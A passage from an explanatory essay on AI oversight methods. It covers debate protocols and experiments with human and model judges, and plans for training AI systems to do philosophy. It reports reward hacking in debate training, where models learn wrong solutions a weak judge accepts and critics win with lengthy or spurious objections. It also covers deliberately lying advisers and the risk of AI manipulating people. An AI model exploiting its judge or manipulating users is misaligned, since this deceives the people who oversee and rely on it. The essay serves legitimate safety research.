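In the last round, if Alice says that Bob's probability p for a claim is too low, she scores 1 − p if the person finds the claim true and −p if they find it false. Suppose her argument has ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but says that all ten can't be true together. If Alice chooses one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, so the obfuscated argument earns her nothing on average, even though Bob never found the false claim.

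But Bob could give the same probabilities when all ten claims are true. An honest Alice would then gain only 0.1 by correcting one of these probabilities, even though Bob has rejected a correct conclusion. The protocol compensates by increasing the rewards in later rounds. How much they must increase depends on how easily errors in the smaller claims can overturn the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a stability number, *ρ*. If each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*. The argument above has a *ρ* of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion certain to be false.

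An argument that combines many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority requires at least two of the 8 to be wrong. If two of the 8, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. It would still be 4 with 800 favourable studies out of 1,200. An argument in which all 1,200 claims had to be true would have a *ρ* of 1,200.

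The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable enough. It also shows that if Alice is dishonest, an honest Bob can win on average with limited extra computation, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a correct but unstable argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. They add that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

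This is an advance on the theory of debate, but the amount of computation the theorem allows for can be very large. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With a *ρ* of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough that a dishonest Alice gains less than this, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the accuracy required. The bound also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. The bound is an upper limit, so a trained model might need much less computation.

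The original version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version gives the new definition.

### Judges who had not read the story

Testing debate requires debaters who know more than the judge, and researchers have usually arranged this by hiding information from the judge. In the only experiment in the 2018 proposal, the judge was a small neural network that received six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

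Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debates between people about science-fiction stories. In each debate, two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. Many of the debaters were from New York University's debate team. The judge, who had not read the story, saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software guaranteed were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions with language models as the debaters.

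| Judges | Debaters or adviser | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate helped more when the advisers were good at lying. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so its judges had little need for an opponent to expose it. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. As supporters of debate would hope, this made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser.

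Many mistakes in the human debates seemed avoidable. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other. Judges lost a twentieth of a point for each extra round, a small penalty that gave them some reason to stop early.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 instead of fiction. The models could cite evidence, but judges could not see the scientific articles behind it. People judged 70.1% of claims correctly after a debate, and debate did 10% better overall than a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptical judges who had initially misjudged claims.

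### Judges with nothing hidden from them

A judge who hasn't seen the story is weak in an unusual way, because they can't work out the answer however long they think. Two debaters who reveal the right quotations are therefore bound to be useful. By contrast, a city official with ten minutes to spend on the airport may have all the reports but no time to read them and think them through.

Debate has done less well when no information is hidden from the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate beat a single adviser only if the judge was above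 a certain level of ability.

The newest test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, so the judge read about 600 words at most.

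Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement is encouraging because the debaters had no secret text, but 57.6% is still poor for a two-option question. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. If there were 92 judges, the final score is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Some of the rise could come from debate making misinformed judges unsure, which is useful but much less so than helping them find the right answer.

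Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related topic that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as the benefit carrying over, but the change was not statistically significant. The best result came from combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Language models gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

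When groups of similar language models discussed the debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. This is some evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found something similar when language models tried to persuade people. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident of the answer, and arguing for the truth gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. But these conversations lacked the opponent that debate relies on to expose false claims.

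### Training models to win

Most of these experiments used models without debate training, so they can't show what happens when a model has thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems similar to those in AIME. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them. In the debate version, the first model also learned to act as a critic of its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

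| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. Its best score was only two points higher than with the judge alone, but the scores diverged as training went on. With no critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This stability matters more than the two points, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

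The result depended on keeping critiques short. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but acknowledge that short critiques leave out useful explanations. They expect debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

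The experiment also doesn't show whether the reasoning improved. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning, so a critic who correctly objected to the faulty step in Ana's journey should lose. A developer could instead tell the judge to reject any solution with a real flaw, as DeepSeek did with its proof verifier, but nobody seems to have compared the two instructions in debate training.

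Debate also succeeds less often as the debaters become more capable relative to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Whether longer study would give the same verdict

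None of these studies compared a judge's verdict after a debate with the same judge's verdict after long study. The nearest comparison comes from the story questions. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but that everyone who could read it without a time limit got right. Judges in the human debates were right 84% of the time, so they agreed that often with other people who had read the whole story at leisure.

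Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge with the full story would score about 92.5% rather than 100%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Khan and colleagues didn't test people with the full text either, and used a figure of 89% from the researchers who created the questions. On these figures, a debate comes fairly close to an unhurried reading. But reading a short story takes much less time than considered judgement, and the questions were about what happened in the story, which a reader can settle by checking the text.

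In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested debates in which the experts have much more time than the judge. A study of this idea could give everyone the same reports on a question such as whether to build an airport. Some people would read a ten-minute debate, give a verdict, and then spend a week on the reports. Others would spend a week on the reports without seeing the debate. Comparing the first group's answers before and after the week would show how well a short debate predicts a person's later view. If the two groups ended the week with different answers, the debate would have changed the judgement it was supposed to predict.

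## Philosophy, where there is no answer key

A city official who spent a week with the reports might learn how many people would use a new airport, but not how much the lost sleep of 5,000 residents should count against shorter journeys for five million passengers. The second question is philosophical, and nothing that happens later, even if the airport is built, will show which weighting was right.

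Without agreed answers, outcome supervision cannot check a model's conclusions. A developer could reward a model for reaching a particular philosopher's conclusion, but other philosophers would reject that conclusion. The developer could still train the model to imitate the large body of philosophical writing, or grade each step of its arguments. Either way, the developer has to decide what the training should aim for. One possible target is people's considered judgement, though a model's ability to predict it is harder to test without an answer key.

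### Principles and cases

Many moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls described in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people start with moral judgements made in conditions suited to careful thought, then consider general principles that might fit those judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they can revise either one. They reach reflective equilibrium when they no longer feel inclined to revise any of their judgements, principles or theories.

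The principle that saving more lives is always right is inconsistent with the judgement that a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five others. Suppose Clara and David each find both convincing, but David is surer of the principle. We treat each person's two starting beliefs as independent, then rule out that both are true. The table uses invented figures to show how each person's confidence divides among the remaining possibilities.

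| | Confidence in the principle | Confidence in the judgement | Keeps only the principle | Keeps only the judgement | Drops both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 70% | 90% | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| David | 95% | 90% | 66% | 31% | 3% |

Clara will probably give up the principle, and David will probably decide that the surgeon may kill the patient, even though they started with the same two beliefs and followed the same procedure. Real reflection would involve many more cases and theories, which might lead them to agree, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

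### Human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, asks what kind of philosophy AI systems should do. He sees much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, a philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief. Then someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Their belief is true and justified, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge, so the philosopher has to change either the definition or the judgement. A similar problem arises when a model is given a case unlike anything in its training data, because several ways of extending a concept may fit all the familiar cases.

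Some of these extensions may have no objectively correct answer. Carlsmith's example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. People who share values could still extend them differently, and they might care about extending them in their own way without being able to say what that way is. This is why he writes of "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. If he is right, teaching a model ethics may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

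That would change the case for ignoring human reasoning during training. R1-Zero could develop its own way of doing mathematics because a program could check its answers. In ethics, a model that reasoned in its own way might reach conclusions that people would never endorse, and no program could detect this. Carlsmith acknowledges that people also reflect in different ways, so a developer would still have to decide whose philosophy to use.

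Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has to solve philosophy before building advanced AI. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, and it takes no subtle reasoning to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. He is more worried about manipulation, which he thinks could be an existential catastrophe if AI did it to people systematically. Suppose an assistant can predict that an official will reject an airport if she hears recordings of the noise, but approve it if she sees a table of average decibels. It could ask her which presentation is fairer, but her reply might depend on how it phrased the question. If there were no time to ask, or the situation were too complicated for any person to understand, the assistant would have to extend the concept of manipulation by itself, in a way that people would accept.

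He separates the capability to do philosophy in a way people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the capability by default, though perhaps later than we would like. The disposition is harder to get, because a model could predict exactly how people would extend the idea of manipulation and still act on a different standard. Even perfect prediction of people's considered judgement would therefore give a developer only the capability.

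Carlsmith's research proposals combine imitation with grading:

- Collect excellent human examples, especially of people applying a concept to a new case they actually face, and train related skills such as law, mathematics and calibrated forecasting.
- Have the best human judges grade reasoning that they could not have produced, then use methods such as debate to go beyond human grading.
- Let models reflect on their own ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves in a contained setting, to see where they end up.
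- Use tools that show how a model is reasoning, and get AI help with all of this work.

Wei Dai replied in the comments on Carlsmith's essay that human examples and grades are slow and expensive to collect, and that human grading doesn't seem safe against a superhuman system optimising for high grades. He also worried that a model might look competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy.

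Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to image generators that kept drawing hands with six fingers. Developers could take more photographs of hands, they understood the anatomy, and anyone could spot a bad result. Dai thought philosophy had none of these advantages. A critic answered that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand power to it, and that bad economic policies can also look good. Dai replied that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies, and that AIs optimised for persuasion could use bad philosophical arguments that people wouldn't know how to resist. His reply to the critic's first point seems right, because that point assumes people can tell good philosophy from persuasive philosophy.

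### Using checkable questions to choose a method

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The essay credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the plan it calls arguably the most promising.

1. Train several highly capable systems to follow different rules of reasoning, which might differ in how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity.
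2. Test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting.
3. Keep the rules that do best.
4. Ask the systems that follow them the philosophical questions.

The plan uses outcomes only to select a process, by deciding which set of written rules to keep. In R1-Zero's training, by contrast, outcomes could reinforce any habit that led to right answers, whether or not anyone could describe it. Choosing one set of rules out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, which leaves little room for rules that fit the tests by accident. But the systems may have learned habits from outcomes in earlier training, and these could affect their philosophy without appearing in the rules.

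Shulman set out his own version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He would write the rules in ordinary language and have an AI grade whether reasoning followed them. One rule might be to consider how an argument would look if the political sides were swapped. Scientists could measure how each rule affects accuracy on questions with knowable answers. The plan combines both kinds of supervision, since the AI grades the reasoning process using rules chosen for their effect on accuracy. Shulman wanted as small and simple a set of rules as possible, because an enormous set could list the answer to every test question.

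He compared this with reforms in science. He said that about half the studies in prestigious journals replicate, whereas studies that a journal accepts before anyone has seen the results replicate roughly as well as they claim to. He would also test the rules by training an AI to obey them while deceiving people, which would fail if the rules were good. Shulman expected such rules to improve reasoning on hard topics, probably dramatically, but did not claim that they would settle every question. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and proposes trusting the answers.

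The main objection is that methods that work in mathematics and forecasting may not work in philosophy. Suppose two sets of rules differ only in how they treat a moral judgement that conflicts with a simple principle: one requires giving up the judgement, while the other allows keeping it if it is strong enough. Both sets will get the same scores in mathematics and forecasting, where the difference never matters, but they will lead to different answers about the surgeon. The sets are tied, as Barnes's two rules for recognising huskies were, and no number of extra mathematics questions would show which is better.

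A more general rule, such as distrusting any intuition that conflicts with a simple theory, could affect the scores. It might work well in physics, where intuitions are often wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether moral intuitions are unreliable in the same way.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan could fail this way, but doubts that anything else could give more assurance. A reader at Forethought, which published the essay, replied that people could also ask whether the rules seem plausible in themselves, and adjust for known differences between fields. The author suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are confident about. The reader pointed out that somebody would need a philosophical method to decide which answers to mark as right.

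Transfer looks more likely if philosophy is an ordinary branch of inquiry. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) explores this view, which it attributes to the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He regards philosophy as a science that, like mathematics, is not a natural science. Even so, someone would have to show that the specific rules that help with forecasting also help with ethics.

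Shulman suggested testing whether a system could have predicted quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900. This comes closer to philosophy because it requires judgement when the evidence is thin. But there are few discoveries of this size, and they are not independent. A model trained on the right answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so that question is no longer a fair test.

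### Letting each generation grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AI systems and developers use the grades to train systems that reason somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. Graders assess the quality of the reasoning and mostly ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. Every level therefore uses process supervision, though each grade may cover a whole argument rather than a single step.

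The ladder works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. The essay gives the example of Derek Parfit, whose skill is much easier to recognise than to match. Another reader at Forethought didn't find it obvious that people are better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it.

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) provides some evidence about how well models grade. In it, one copy of a model repeatedly attacked a definition with counterexamples, and another copy repaired the definition after each attack. For example, against "a game is an activity done for fun", a model described a professional poker player who was stressed and not enjoying the match. Five human raters, all philosophers or linguists by training, accepted the counterexample, and so did the model judge, Claude Opus 4.5.

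On 60 counterexamples, though, the judge accepted 60% and the five human raters accepted an average of 32%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a rater and the judge, the judge had accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. Four of the five raters said that make-believe without rules isn't a game, but the judge counted it as one, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists.

In a longer test with a mixture of models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds. The judge's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after about two rounds, while the share of counterexamples it rated valid fell from 48% to 9%. Most of the later repairs therefore responded to counterexamples that even a lenient judge rejected.

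This is a warning for the ladder. Nobody trained the models on the judge's verdicts, but if developers did, a judge this lenient would reward many objections that philosophers think are bad. Models might also learn to sound authoritative, just as the critics in debate training learned to write at length. The human standard is uncertain too. Agreement between pairs of raters was only slight to fair (kappa from 0.10 to 0.38), and the judge's agreement with their majority verdict was about the same (0.42).

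*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with more careful ratings. The team collected 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compared models' ratings of the arguments with experts' ratings. The earlier *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* explains that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions in these fields. The dataset's raters scored correctness and clarity separately, which should make it harder for a well-written but bad argument to get a high mark.

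These ratings make up 60% of the index. The rest comes from questions about decision theory and from checks of logical consistency, such as whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A". In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where random guessing scores 0. Expert ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score was about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, so models may soon match these experts at judging arguments.

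Matching the experts would be enough for the lowest level, but it wouldn't show that the higher levels work. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model trained on these ratings would learn her standards, including any mistakes in them. To check the ratings, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. That is roughly nine minutes of discussion per argument, which is careful but far from considered judgement.

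If the tenth generation of models prefers arguments that the first would have rejected, people can't tell whether it has made progress or drifted unless they understand its reasons. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different series of models and trusting the conclusions they agree on. But models that learned from much of the same human text could share mistakes, as copies of one person would. They could also keep disagreeing, because, as Bentham's Bulldog admits, the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian.

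### Where reflection starts

Both plans improve reasoning, but better reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more consistent. David's views after reflection are as consistent as Clara's. If one of them is wrong, the error comes from how strongly that person believed the principle at the start.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, studied a similar process in language models and linked it to reflective equilibrium. They score a complete set of answers by how probable the model finds it:

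coherence = log *P*(answer 1) + log *P*(answer 2, given answer 1) + log *P*(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

A program repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Over time it tends towards sets of answers that support one another. According to the theory, this can make a model more accurate without new outside information, because the model's prior, learned from its original training, already contains a lot of information about the truth.

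The main theorem concerns learning from a few labelled answers, with a penalty for sets of answers that are improbable under the prior. The best guaranteed accuracy comes from the prior that most closely matches how the true answers arise. A model that has read a huge amount of text is probably the best prior available for factual questions. On ethics, however, that text records what people have believed, so if most of the writers shared a prejudice, making the answers more coherent could entrench it. The theorem therefore supports the worry about starting points, and in philosophy nobody can measure how good the prior is.

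Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training superintelligent systems will also give them better intuitions, free of biases such as ignoring the scale of a problem. Better intuitions may well correct some errors, but they would not settle whether Clara or David was right, because neither misjudged the numbers.

Some philosophers would object to the procedure. Anthony DiGiovanni suggested in a comment to Carlsmith that building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy could be a mistake. Critics of the method doubt that a reaction to a single case should count directly as evidence about morality. For example, the judgement about the surgeon might come from disgust at the operation. If so, training a model to seek equilibrium would teach it to treat disgust as evidence. Carlsmith's proposal doesn't depend on reflective equilibrium, since he had said only that philosophy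 "typically" works this way.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the method requires more than consistency. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as a balance between coherence and starting judgements that have some support of their own but can still turn out to be wrong. This answers the complaint that the method would accept any consistent set of beliefs. But it doesn't settle which starting judgements deserve support, and a developer would have to decide that before training a model to use the method.

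Dai's broader objection is that people disagree so much, even within one tradition, that a lot of human philosophy and many ways of doing it must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else, try to reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or look for a compromise, but none of these seems acceptable to him. In another discussion, Dai said the problem seems to need a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values, and a solution so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

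Few ideas in philosophy have ever met that standard. Carlsmith thinks people only need to take the next few steps well, and could leave many of the delicate questions until they have safe AI systems to help. He worries that the question of manipulation can't be left until then, because the systems that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the people who rely on them.
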